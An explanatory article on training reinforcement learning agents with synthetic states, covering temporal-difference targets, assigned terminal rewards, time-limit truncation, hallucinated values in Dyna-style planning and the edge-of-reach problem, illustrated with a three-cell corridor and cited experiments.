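# Training reinforcement learning agents on synthetic states their environment would rarely produce

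## How an agent learns values, and where synthetic states come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a warehouse. After each action, the agent observes its new situation and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward.

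Real experience of this kind can be slow to gather, and some of it is dangerous. A delivery robot that learns about staircases by falling down them will soon break. Developers therefore also train agents on *synthetic states*, which are situations the agent did not reach by acting. A learned simulator may produce them, or an engineer may set them up by hand. They often look much like what the agent meets anyway. But the environment would seldom or never produce some of them, so the agent learns to predict reward in states where it will have little chance to find out that a prediction was wrong. How much this matters depends on how the learning rule uses the prediction for one state to update the prediction for another.

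### Values and the one-step target

In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a goal G at the far end. It starts in A and can step left or right. Stepping into G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step gives 0. The agent's current cell is the *state*, the step is the *action*, and the rule for picking an action in each state is the agent's *policy*. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. If γ = 0.9 and the policy is to always step right, the value of C is 1, B is 0.9 and A is 0.81.

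The agent does not know these numbers and must estimate them. It could walk to the end of the episode, add up what it received, and move its estimates towards that sum (Monte Carlo learning). Temporal-difference learning waits for a single step only. In its simplest form, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

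Here s is the state the agent leaves, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is a step size. The sum r + γV(s′) is the *learning target*. The agent observed r, but γV(s′) depends on its current estimate of the next state's value. Using that estimate in the target is called *bootstrapping*. If s′ is a terminal state, one after which the episode ends, the target is just r, since no further reward follows.

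Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α is 1. On the first walk down the corridor, A and B both get a target of 0 because the estimates ahead of them are still 0, and only C's estimate rises, to 1. On the second walk B's estimate rises to 0.9, and on the third A's rises to 0.81. The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one cell per walk. Errors spread backward in the same way. If V(C) were mistakenly 5, the next visit to B would set V(B) to 4.5.

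Gammelli and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Monte Carlo targets are unbiased because they consist of rewards the agent actually received. Temporal-difference targets have some bias, but they also have less variance and let the agent learn before an episode ends. In ordinary training, the bias tends to shrink because the agent returns to C and corrects its estimate. If real experience never leads to a state, an arbitrary estimate of its value (a *hallucinated value*) can persist and keep affecting the targets of other states.

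To choose actions, many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The best known, Q-learning, uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means it can learn about the best policy from transitions that another policy generated. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, the policy that gathers the data then determines only which estimates get updated. The formula uses a state, an action, a reward and a next state, regardless of where they came from, so an engineer can feed it invented transitions without changing the learning code.

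A table with one entry per state works for a corridor, but an agent that sees through a camera uses a neural network instead, which takes the state as input and outputs value estimates. This is called *function approximation*, and it has two consequences for synthetic states. All states share one set of weights, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The network also outputs estimates for any input of the right shape, even if nothing like it occurred in training.

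Deep Q-networks (DQN), which combine Q-learning with such a network, add a *replay buffer*. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018) describes how the algorithm stores every observed transition in the buffer and draws a batch from it uniformly at random at each training step. The agent therefore learns from the same transition many times, which makes better use of sound data but also repeats the effect of any faulty transition.

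### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

An agent that always steps right in the corridor learns nothing about what lies to the left of A. The policy determines which states the agent sees, and so which estimates it corrects. *Explore-Go* (2024) formalizes this with the *on-policy distribution*, the share of time the agent spends in each state as the number of episodes grows without limit. The usual objective does not reward knowledge beyond that distribution. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) argues that if the agent will always start where it started in training, then once it has found the best policy, becoming optimal in states off that policy's path would be wasted effort and might take up network capacity needed for the states on it.

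Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by this dependence on the policy:

- *On-policy states* are those that the agent meets, with more than a negligible probability, when it follows its own policy from its usual starting point.
- *Off-policy states* are those that some other policy would reach from the same starting point but this agent's policy does not.
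- *Unreachable states* are those that no policy reaches from there, although the rules of the environment still determine what would happen in them.

Their example is a grid on which the agent starts at a fixed square on the left and must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never stand in the upper left corner. Yet that corner is a perfectly good square, and an agent placed there could still walk to the goal. The requirement that the rules must cover the state keeps out random arrangements of pixels, from which nobody would expect an agent to play well. (An "off-policy state" is a place, by the way, and "off-policy learning" a method; the two terms are easy to run together.)

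The classification describes where a state lies relative to the agent's behaviour. This is separate from whether the state is synthetic, which depends on who put it into training. A simulator can produce a synthetic state that the agent visits often, and such a state does little harm. Problems arise when synthetic states are also *off-distribution*, meaning either off-policy or unreachable.

Witty and colleagues rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could edit its internal state and test agents in off-policy and unreachable states. In Amidar, the player traces the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They trained a strong variant of DQN until its reward levelled off at about 50 million actions, then started it in states it had not chosen. The off-policy states were positions from human games, positions from the middle of other agents' games, and positions the agent itself reached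 after 10 or 20 random actions. To create unreachable states, they removed or shifted enemies, added a line to the board, marked one to four lines as already filled, or moved the player's starting square.

With a single line filled in, the agent collected about a tenth of its usual reward, even though this change if anything brings the level closer to completion. After changes to the filled lines or to the starting square, it often stood still until an enemy caught it. Agents trained on these boards from the beginning reached 77 and 90 per cent of the normal reward, so the boards were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on boards with enemies removed reached only 14 per cent, so a poor score there is weaker evidence of a failure to generalise. The original agent's value estimates were also inaccurate away from its usual states. On-policy errors were small and scattered evenly around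 zero, but the network always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, and the gap was larger for the unreachable ones.

That "always" may not hold in other set-ups. Rewards here were 0 or 1, so an agent that freezes has a true value near zero, and almost any error must be an overestimate. A later experiment found estimates that looked too low. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), agents controlling simulated robots took over mid-run from other, independently trained agents. The *critic* is the network that produces an agent's value estimates. When an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) took over a humanoid body from another SAC agent and ran on successfully, its critic's estimates averaged about 305 for the states where it took over, against about 590 for the agent's own states. Together, the two results suggest that value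 estimates in unfamiliar states are unreliable and can be too high or too low.

The two studies agree on performance. Agents that Lan and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm, failed 3.9 per cent of the time from their own humanoid states and 81.6 per cent of the time from those of other PPO agents. The states of six humanoid agents hardly overlapped, even when they were trained with the same algorithm. The body made a large difference, though. On a four-legged robot, which does not easily fall over, failure rates stayed at or below about 10 per cent.

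Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited Atari games, making most of them easier, for example by stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. Human players did better on 13 of 15 altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents tested, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Some of the edits change the game's rules as well as its state, so this study tested somewhat more than Witty and colleagues did.

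One remedy in the Amidar study was to begin each training episode with 50 random actions. Agents trained this way collected almost twice as much reward as the baseline from human starting positions and from all the unreachable ones, and they beat it in every condition. The random actions only widened the range of real states in training, yet the agents also did better from states that could never have occurred. Off-distribution training can evidently help, at least when the outcomes come from the environment itself.

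### Where synthetic states come from

The oldest systematic source of synthetic states is a learned model of the environment. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, an architecture in which the agent learns from both real and hypothetical steps. After each real step, the agent updates its values and its model, which predicts the next state and the reward. It then takes k hypothetical steps, using the model to predict their outcomes, and updates its values from them with the same rule. In a 6-by-9 maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, an agent with k = 100 generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, each trip extended what the agent had learned by only one step, as in the corridor above.

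Dyna reduces the experience an agent needs, but not the computation. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports a maze problem on which Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience and Q-learning 531,000, while Dyna did about six times as much computing. Early Dyna was also a mild case of synthetic training. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when the model is a table and the world is deterministic, simulating one step from a state already visited amounts to replaying a memory. Simulated experience is invented only when the model must predict something it has not seen. Sutton's agents already did some of this, because he had the model return zero reward and an unchanged state for actions they had never tried. He also added a bonus for actions not tried recently, so that the agent would try them and learn their real effects.

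With neural networks, the mixing of real and simulated experience goes further. The Dyna-DQN agent in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* starts its simulations from recent real states but stores the simulated transitions in the same replay buffer as the real ones, and each training batch contains some of both.

Resets are another source of synthetic states. An engineer can start a simulated episode in any state, and the environment's own rules apply from there. Lan and colleagues added states from other trained agents to a new agent's starting points. The more of these other agents they used, the better the new one coped with takeovers. As a substitute that takes less compute, they restarted each agent from points on its own old trajectories, which cut the failure rate of SAC agents by more than two thirds in most settings.

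Generative models produce the state itself. *Dyna Planning using a Feature Based Generative Model* (2018) uses one as Dyna's simulator. An earlier approach for large problems predicted only the expected next state, as an average over features, which can be misleading. For example, if a door will be either open or shut, the average is a half-open door, which may never occur. A generative model can sample an open door or a shut one, but its samples are not guaranteed to be states the environment permits.

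Developers can also leave the environment unchanged and train the agent to withstand perturbed observations. SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO, two methods in the comparison by Lan and colleagues, do this. Such training mostly covers states close to familiar ones. On a two-legged walking robot, agents trained with these methods failed after 75 to 89 per cent of takeovers, slightly more often than ordinary PPO agents.

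A designer can write a failure into the training data by hand. A driving agent's data could include the entry "left the road, reward −100, episode over" even though no car ever left the road. The −100 is then an *assigned terminal reward*. For a language model, the state is the text in its context and the action is the text it adds. A developer can paste in an invented log of a long coding session that ends with a failed test, and start training from there.

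### What can be wrong with a synthetic transition

A transition consists of a state, an action, a next state, a reward and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. Errors in different parts cause different problems, which are easy to see in the corridor once its values have settled at 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

*The state can be wrong.* Suppose training includes a cell D behind a wall, which no walk from A can reach. If D follows the corridor's rules, its target may be right. In a table, training on D changes only V(D). A network uses the same weights to estimate the values of all four cells, so training on D can also change the estimates for A, B and C, for better or worse. A garbled image is worse than D because the environment has no rule for it, so no target for it could be correct.

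*The next state can be wrong.* The agent steps right from B, but the model predicts that it lands in A. The target for B becomes 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, instead of 0.9. A is at least a real cell with a sound value. If the model predicts a state that does not exist, the target depends on whatever value the network returns for it.

*The reward or the flag can be wrong even when the states are perfectly realistic.* The agent steps from B to C, and both cells are recorded correctly, but the entry wrongly marks the episode as over. The value of C no longer counts, so the target for B falls from 0.9 to 0. If the designer has also attached a reward of −1, the target is −1.

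The sources of synthetic states differ in which of these parts they leave to the environment:

| Source | State | Next state | Reward and end-of-episode flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, one step from a real state | real | predicted | usually predicted |
| Reset to a chosen state | chosen | from the environment | from the environment |
| Generative model | generated | usually generated | predicted or assigned |
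| Perturbed observation | real, but seen with an error | real, but seen with an error | from the environment |
| Hand-written failure | real or invented | invented | assigned |
| Text written into a language model's context | written by a developer | that text plus the model's own output | from whatever scores the output |

The first row applies only to a single step. If the simulation continues, the next transition starts from the predicted state, so any error in the prediction becomes an error in the starting state. *Organizing Experience*, a 2018 comparison of replay with learned models, notes that a wrong model can in this way produce hypothetical states that match nothing in the real world, which replayed transitions cannot do.

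## What an assigned terminal reward does to the learning target

The end-of-episode flag is a single bit, yet it can change the learning target more than any other part of a transition. Standard code includes it in the target as a number d, which is 1 if the episode ended at s′ and 0 if it did not:

r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

This is the ordinary one-step target when d = 0, and only r remains when d = 1, which is correct if the environment really ended the episode. But if a designer sets d to 1 and also chooses r, that number replaces the agent's whole estimate of future reward.

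An assigned terminal reward stays fixed throughout training, whereas an ordinary target improves as the estimate for the next state improves. Real transitions from the same state can only dilute the assigned reward's effect, because the value estimate settles near the average of all its targets. One advantage of the terminal flag is that it removes V(s′) from the target, so a hallucinated value at s′ cannot affect the target.

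### A penalty in the corridor

In the corridor, where A, B and C are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.9, suppose a designer adds invented failures to the data, so that one in ten training transitions for stepping right from B ends in a made-up terminal state with a reward of −10. The other nine still lead to C and have a target of 0.9. The average target for B is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.81 − 1 = −0.19

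and the value of A falls to 0.9 × (−0.19) = −0.171. The real corridor is unchanged, and an agent that keeps stepping right still reaches the goal every time. But an agent that paces back and forth between A and B earns 0 for ever, and 0 now looks better than −0.171.

The estimated value of stepping right from B depends on both the size of the penalty and its frequency. With a penalty of −C, the estimate falls below 0 once the share of invented transitions exceeds 0.9/(0.9 + C), which is 47 per cent for a penalty of −1 and about 8 per cent for −10.

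Some designers charge the penalty at every step instead. They send the agent to an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself and pays −C each time. The total is −C − γC − γ²C and so on, which adds up to −C/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a penalty of −10 per step is therefore worth −100. The average target for B becomes 0.81 − 10 = −9.19, and fewer than one invented transition in a hundred would make pacing look better. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the same −10 per step is worth −1,000. An engineer who raises the discount factor thus makes the absorbing penalty ten times heavier without touching the reward, while a penalty paid once stays at −10. (How large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of danger depends on what it could gain by taking the risk.)

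### Why zero is not neutral

Setting d = 1 and adding no penalty still assigns a value to the ending, even if the designer meant to avoid doing so. It fixes the value of everything after the end at exactly 0, and the agent compares that 0 with the return it expects from continuing.

Suppose every step in the corridor now adds −1 to the reward, and a pit beside A ends the episode. Walking to the goal has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.9, because the reward of 1 for reaching the goal cancels the −1 on the last step. Jumping into the pit has a return of −1, so the agent jumps. If every step instead adds 1, walking to the goal has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, but pacing forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent never finishes.

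In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) examined this problem in robot control. He argues that a terminal value of zero is uninformative only if rewards average out to zero, which they seldom do. He considers overvaluing an ending more serious than undervaluing it, because an agent that overvalues it may learn to seek its own failure, while one that undervalues it just keeps exploring.

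He tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. The original rewards are positive, and he subtracted 10 at every step to make them all negative. Under the zero rule, a SAC-based agent averaged a return of about 8,660 with positive rewards and 35.5 with negative ones. A PPO-based agent averaged about 5,500 with positive rewards and 35.6 with negative ones. He trained twelve agents per condition, and in the negative condition their scores hardly varied, so they probably all failed in the same way.

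Kobayashi notes that in theory such an offset should not change the best policy. This holds if the task never ends, or if the offset also applies after the end. In the pit example, if both endings kept incurring a penalty of 1 per step forever, walking to the goal would beat jumping by 0.81, the walk's original value. Under the zero rule, the offset does change the best policy. The pendulum agent then receives a small penalty at every step even when it balances well, and falling ends the penalties. The agents may well have learned correctly from incorrect targets.

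In imitation learning, the designer may not even know the sign of the rewards. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and rewards the agent for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Let D be the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that both versions implicitly assign 0 to everything after the episode ends. The first therefore rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and the second for ending it, regardless of what the expert did.

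They illustrate this with an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could step back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The backward step earns about 0, because the expert never takes it, but the imitator then collects the first step's reward twice. At γ = 0.99, the detour lowers the imitator's return only if the first step's reward is below about 2 per cent of the last step's. In their calculation, a fully trained discriminator would assign about 0.3 to the first step and 0.477 to the last, a ratio of 63 per cent, so the agent gets a higher return by looping.

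Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned this into a pair of diagnostic tests in *DERAIL*. The agent can alternate between two states until ten steps have passed, or leave early for a terminal state. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. They ran three public implementations of GAIL, 15 times each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. A good GAIL score on a task with variable-length episodes may therefore mean only that the implementation's bias happened to suit the task.

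### Endings and time limits

Many training episodes stop only because time has run out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from termination by the environment. Even when a task has no natural end, engineers cut episodes short, which is called *truncation*, so that the agent can start again somewhere else. Setting d = 1 at a truncation gives the wrong target because it leaves out the rewards that would have followed.

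Their example is a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, γ is 0.99, and episodes stop after three steps. From a cell next to the large goal, moving in is worth 49. One cell further away, the correct value without a time limit is −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. A third of the moves from that cell fall on the last step of an episode. If the code treats a timeout as termination, the target for those moves is just −1, and the average target drops to about 31.3. Another cell back, the value is 19.7 instead of 46. The large goal's effect on the values fades within a few cells, so the agent always heads for the nearest goal.

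As a remedy, Pardo and colleagues propose setting d = 1 only when the environment itself ends the episode and bootstrapping from the last state otherwise. They trained a simulated one-legged robot this way, with episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task. If only the distance covered in a fixed time counts, reaching the limit does end the task and d = 1 is correct, but the agent needs to observe how much time is left. Otherwise the same state is sometimes followed by more steps and sometimes by none, and the agent learns an average value that is wrong for both cases. With the remaining time as an input, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. A length limit on a language model's answer raises the same question of whether the limit is part of the task.

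Kobayashi noted that by 2023 standard benchmark software had begun to report time-outs separately from true endings. His own simulations still treated running out of time as an ending, which may partly explain why the zero rule did poorly in them. On a running task called Cheetah, his SAC-based agent scored 433 with the zero rule and 709 when it ignored the flag.

Stopping a rollout inside a learned model after, say, five steps also truncates it, so its last transition should have d = 0. The target then uses the value of the last state, but that value may never have been trained.

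### End flags for generated transitions

A developer can also compute a generated transition's flag from the environment's own rule, instead of predicting it with a model or writing it in by hand. *RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) does this. The method is for cases where data from the environment of interest are scarce. It uses about a million transitions from one simulated robot and only 5,000 from a version with, for example, half the gravity or a different body. It learns from the large dataset how high-reward transitions differ from low-reward ones, then shifts low-reward transitions from the small dataset in the same direction.

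The results are synthetic, including the reward, but the method sets the termination flag d by applying the target environment's known termination rule to the generated next state. If a robot counts as fallen below a certain height, a generated robot below that height gets d = 1. The method discards transitions that start in a terminal state, since an agent never acts from there. The flag does not mark time limits, consistent with the distinction Pardo and colleagues drew between time limits and termination.

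The rule is exact, but the state it judges may be wrong. Won and colleagues bound the resulting error in the target by a sum of three terms:

- the error in the reward;
- the error in the next state, multiplied by γ and by how steeply the value function can change;
- γ times the largest possible value, if the flag is wrong.

The first two terms shrink smoothly as the generator improves, but the third is either absent or applies in full. If the generated robot is a centimetre too low, the target is slightly off, unless that centimetre puts the robot below the height that counts as a fall. The risk of a larger error therefore depends on how many next states lie close to the boundary between continuing and ending the episode.

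It is unclear how often this happened in the experiments, because generated transitions were replayed in the real simulator to check their next states and rewards, but not their flags. For a two-legged walking robot under half gravity, the generated next state was off by about seven times the length of a typical step, far enough for a correct rule to return a wrong flag. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the error was about a tenth of a step. Even so, adding the synthetic data raised the walker's score from 30.6 to 46.5. The method added at most 1,000 synthetic transitions to the 5,000 real ones in these comparisons, which limits the harm any wrong flags could do.

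### Choosing the terminal value

The zero rule is the special case V_T = 0 of the target r + γ[(1 − d)V(s′) + dV_T], where V_T is the value of whatever follows termination. A designer can fix V_T, tune it, or have the agent learn it.

Kostrikov and colleagues learn the terminal reward. They add an absorbing state after each episode, for both the expert and the agent, and the discriminator assigns it a reward like any other state. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's do not, reaching the absorbing state earns a high reward. The agent could compute the final step's value directly by adding γ/(1 − γ) times the absorbing state's reward to that step's reward, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than learning the value through repeated updates. A likely reason is that at γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so any fluctuation in the absorbing state's learned reward is 99 times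 larger in the target.

This correction has a weakness when a task can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) gives the example of a room where a goal and a strip of lava both end the episode. The expert always ends at the goal, so the absorbing state looks expert-like, but an agent that walks into the lava reaches the same state. In the paper's grid-world tests with more than one kind of ending, agents trained with the correction settled on inferior policies, although the tests used the paper's own version of the algorithm and only three random seeds per method.

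They recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D) instead, which can be positive or negative. Their argument assumes an ideal discriminator that rewards every expert action. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described how, early in training, a non-ideal discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode. The reward therefore works only if the agent gets through that phase.

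Kobayashi makes the terminal value tunable. At the end of an episode, the target is r + γV(s′) − U, the ordinary target minus a non-negative deduction U. The deduction grows with the gap between V(s) and V(s′), and with the gap between V(s) and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the last reward forever. If both gaps are zero, little was changing when the episode stopped, and U is zero. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 scales U, and setting λ = 0 is equivalent to ignoring the termination flag.

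The corridor shows how far apart these choices are. Suppose the step from B to C wrongly carries an end flag, while the estimates for B and C are still 0.9 and 1:

| Treatment of the flagged step | B's target on that step | B's average target if one step in ten is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag ignored | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kobayashi's rule with λ = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Zero after the end | 0 | 0.81 |
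| −10, paid once | −10 | −0.19 |
| −10 at every step for ever | −100 | −9.19 |

With λ = 0.5, Kobayashi's rule raised the average return on the negative-reward pendulum from about 35 to 6,020 for the PPO-based agent and 8,130 for the SAC-based one. On four harder tasks the results were mixed, and the SAC-based agent did at least as well when it ignored the flag. The rule made a clearer difference on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. An episode failed when a motor drew more than 1 ampere. The reward was always negative and did not depend on the current. With the zero rule, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. When it ignored the flag, it kept repeating the failure. It learned to swing properly only with Kobayashi's rule, though each method had just three trials.

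To compute the deduction, the agent needs V(s′) at a terminal state, where no later step corrects the estimate. Kobayashi acknowledges that this value may be inaccurate. His rule thus reintroduces into the target the kind of hallucinated value that d = 1 would have excluded.

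## How errors spread when real states are valued from synthetic ones

A synthetic state can distort an agent's value estimates even if it has no reward or end flag attached. When training uses it as an ordinary next state, its estimated value becomes part of the learning target for the state before it. That estimate may be hallucinated, meaning it comes only from the network's starting weights and what the network has learned about other states.

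Suppose the corridor's unreachable cell D lies behind a wall to the left of A. An agent that steps left from A bumps into the wall and stays in A. But a learned model was trained mostly on left steps that moved the agent one cell, so it predicts that this step leads to D. If the network returns 2 for D, the simulated target for stepping left from A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than the 0.81 that walking to the goal is worth.

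Real bumps lower the estimate, since each has a target of 0.9 times the value of A, but simulated steps raise it. If half the updates for the left step come from the model, its value x settles at about 1.64, the solution of x = 0.5 × 0.9x + 0.5 × 1.8. The agent therefore keeps walking into the wall. It never enters D, so no real reward can correct D's estimated value of 2.

### The Hallucinated Value Hypothesis

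In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, which first appeared in 2020 as *Hallucinating Value*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues proposed the *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis*. It holds that simulated updates impede learning when they move the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. They proposed that this is a common reason why agents fail when they learn from an imperfect model. It can happen even when the agent could reach the simulated state but hardly ever does, because the state's value has had too few corrections to be reliable.

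BorderWorld, a square grid with a goal in the middle, illustrates the hypothesis. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and no other step gives a reward. The grid is surrounded by a border of squares that no action can reach. Moving west from (3, 1) leads to (2, 1), and the same rule holds almost everywhere, so a neural network that learns from such steps will probably apply it next to the border too. The simulated agent then walks into the border. If unvisited squares start with high values, the real agent comes to prefer the border to the goal.

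An overestimate draws the agent to the place where the model is wrong, so a model that keeps learning may eventually stop predicting the impossible step. But an underestimate leads the agent to avoid the action, so the agent never gathers the data that would correct the model.

### Forward and backward simulation

Dyna, the architecture that mixes real and simulated steps, does not specify how to run the simulation. Aminmansour and colleagues examine two design choices, the direction of the model's predictions and the length of the updates. A *successor model* predicts the state that follows an action, while a *predecessor model* predicts a state from which the action could have led to the current one. With either model, the agent can make *one-step* updates, which bootstrap from the next state, or *multi-step* updates, which add up the rewards along a longer path and bootstrap only from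 the state at its end.

The four resulting variants treat the corridor's cell D differently. Assume A still has its correct value of 0.81, D has a value of 2, and the step size α is 0.1.

One-step successor Dyna simulates the left step from A to D and moves that action's value towards 1.8. If the simulation continues, it may also step right from D back into A, which moves D's value towards 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.73. So the error at D can fade, but only after it has affected A.

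Multi-step successor Dyna extends the same path, but each extension updates only the value of the real state where the path starts. A's estimate moves towards D's value, which stays at 2.

One-step predecessor Dyna works backwards from the real A. It may predict that the agent came from D by stepping right, and lower D's value from 2 to 1.87, which does no harm. But one step further back, it may predict that the agent got to D by stepping left from A. It then moves the value of that left step towards 0.9 × 1.87, or 1.69.

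Multi-step predecessor Dyna can generate the same backward path. It adds the predicted rewards along the path and bootstraps from the real state A at the end, so it does not use D's value. The target for the left step is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. This is less than the 0.81 for stepping right, so the agent heads for the goal.

For this to work, the multi-step update has to grow with the path. A fixed three-step update on a five-step backward path would bootstrap from a simulated state partway along. The method protects only against bad values at the end of the path. The predicted rewards can still be wrong, and so can the state that receives the update. Aminmansour and colleagues consider a wrong starting state less harmful, because a network with enough capacity can fit a remote simulated state without changing its estimates for real ones much.

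### Tests of the hypothesis

In a controlled test, agents used a model of a 42-by-42 BorderWorld that was perfect except that simulated steps could enter the border. All values started at 1, so a border square looked as good as entering the goal. Each algorithm ran 30 times for 250,000 steps at its best settings. A one-step predecessor variant served as a control. It simulates at most one step back, so it also bootstraps only from real states.

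They then tried three standard tasks without planting any error: Catcher, where a paddle catches falling objects; Puddleworld, where the agent navigates around puddles; and Cartpole, where it balances a pole on a cart. Here the model was a neural network trained on 100,000 recorded steps. The starting values were random, some too high and some too low. The table compares the results with plain Q-learning, which uses no model.

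| Variant | Moves real states towards simulated ones? | BorderWorld | Catcher and Puddleworld | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | yes | failed | worse than Q-learning | better than Q-learning |
| Multi-step successor | yes | failed | worse than Q-learning | no better than Q-learning |
| One-step predecessor | yes | failed | worse than Q-learning | better than Q-learning |
| One-step predecessor, one step back only | no | succeeded | good on Catcher, worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld | better than Q-learning |
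| Multi-step predecessor | no | succeeded | best of the variants | better than Q-learning |

The BorderWorld failures closely match the proposed mechanism. After 100,000 steps, the three failing agents had high values along the inside of the border, although the only reward was in the middle of the grid. In the one-step variants, the border's own values had begun to fall, as the corridor example suggests, but too slowly to help. The test shows that hallucinated values can ruin learning, but it does not show how often they do, because it combined a deliberate flaw with optimistic starting values.

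The standard tasks give weaker evidence on that question because nobody measured hallucinated values in them directly, and because the multi-step predecessor variant has the separate advantage of carrying reward information back over many steps at once. That advantage seems to matter. On Puddleworld, the control variant did worse than Q-learning even though it never bootstraps from a simulated state, probably because values spread too slowly. Cartpole also shows that bootstrapping from simulated states does not always ruin learning.

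When the model kept learning during training, with an update every 32 steps, the successor variants improved more than the predecessor ones, and some predecessor agents got much worse. Multi-step predecessor Dyna still did best on Catcher and Puddleworld. On Cartpole the differences shrank, and one-step successor Dyna did well only when it simulated a single step.

What a backward model should predict depends on the policy that gathered its training data. A forward model can have a single right answer, but several states may lead to the same next state, and the policy affects how likely each one is. An agent whose behaviour keeps changing would therefore keep changing what its backward model has to predict. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting their models' training data with a fixed policy.

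### States that a rollout reaches too late

The border squares come from a model error, but Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that even a perfect model can produce untrained values.

They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot act in the environment during training. The usual difficulty is that the target depends on the value of the action the agent would now choose in s′, and the data may contain no example of that action. Model-based methods try to fill this gap by training a model on the data, starting rollouts from recorded states and letting the agent's current policy choose the actions. Because prediction errors accumulate, developers usually stop each rollout after a small number of steps, k.

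Suppose the data for the corridor include only cell A, the model is perfect and k = 2. A rollout goes from A to B to C and stops, which gives two training transitions, A to B and B to C. B is the next state in the first and the starting state in the second, so training updates its value. C appears only as a next state, so training uses its value in B's target but never updates it.

Sims and colleagues call a state like C *edge-of-reach*. For rollouts of k steps from a given set of starting states, some policy reaches the state at step k, and no policy reaches it earlier. (When the model is random, the probability of reaching it earlier must be very small under every policy.) The real agent could easily visit C, but if the network values it at 5, B's value rises towards 4.5 and A's towards 4.05, and further simulation does not correct them.

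In general, an error of ε at the last state adds γ^(k−t) ε to the estimate at step t of the rollout. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, about 95 per cent of the error reaches the starting state. The policy then makes this worse by favouring the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to lead to the most overrated edge states. C's value would stay at 5 if the values were stored in a table, but in a network, raising the values of A and B can also raise C's, which raises B's target again. This may partly explain why values can grow without limit.

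An agent that keeps acting in the real environment could visit C and discover the mistake. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared agents that had this chance with agents that didn't. Without it, the critics' estimates differed markedly from the returns the agents received, although one agent on a four-legged running task seemed little affected. Each true return came from a single sampled trajectory, so the individual errors are noisy.

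### What happens with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues first tested their explanation in a simple environment, a flat plane where each action is a vector added to the agent's position. Episodes last 30 steps. The training rollouts used the true dynamics, but they lasted only 10 steps and started from a small square in the middle. Performance improved for about 25 epochs, after which the policy began to head for places it had not seen. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The value estimates exploded, and the final policy went to an arbitrary spot at the edge regardless of the reward.

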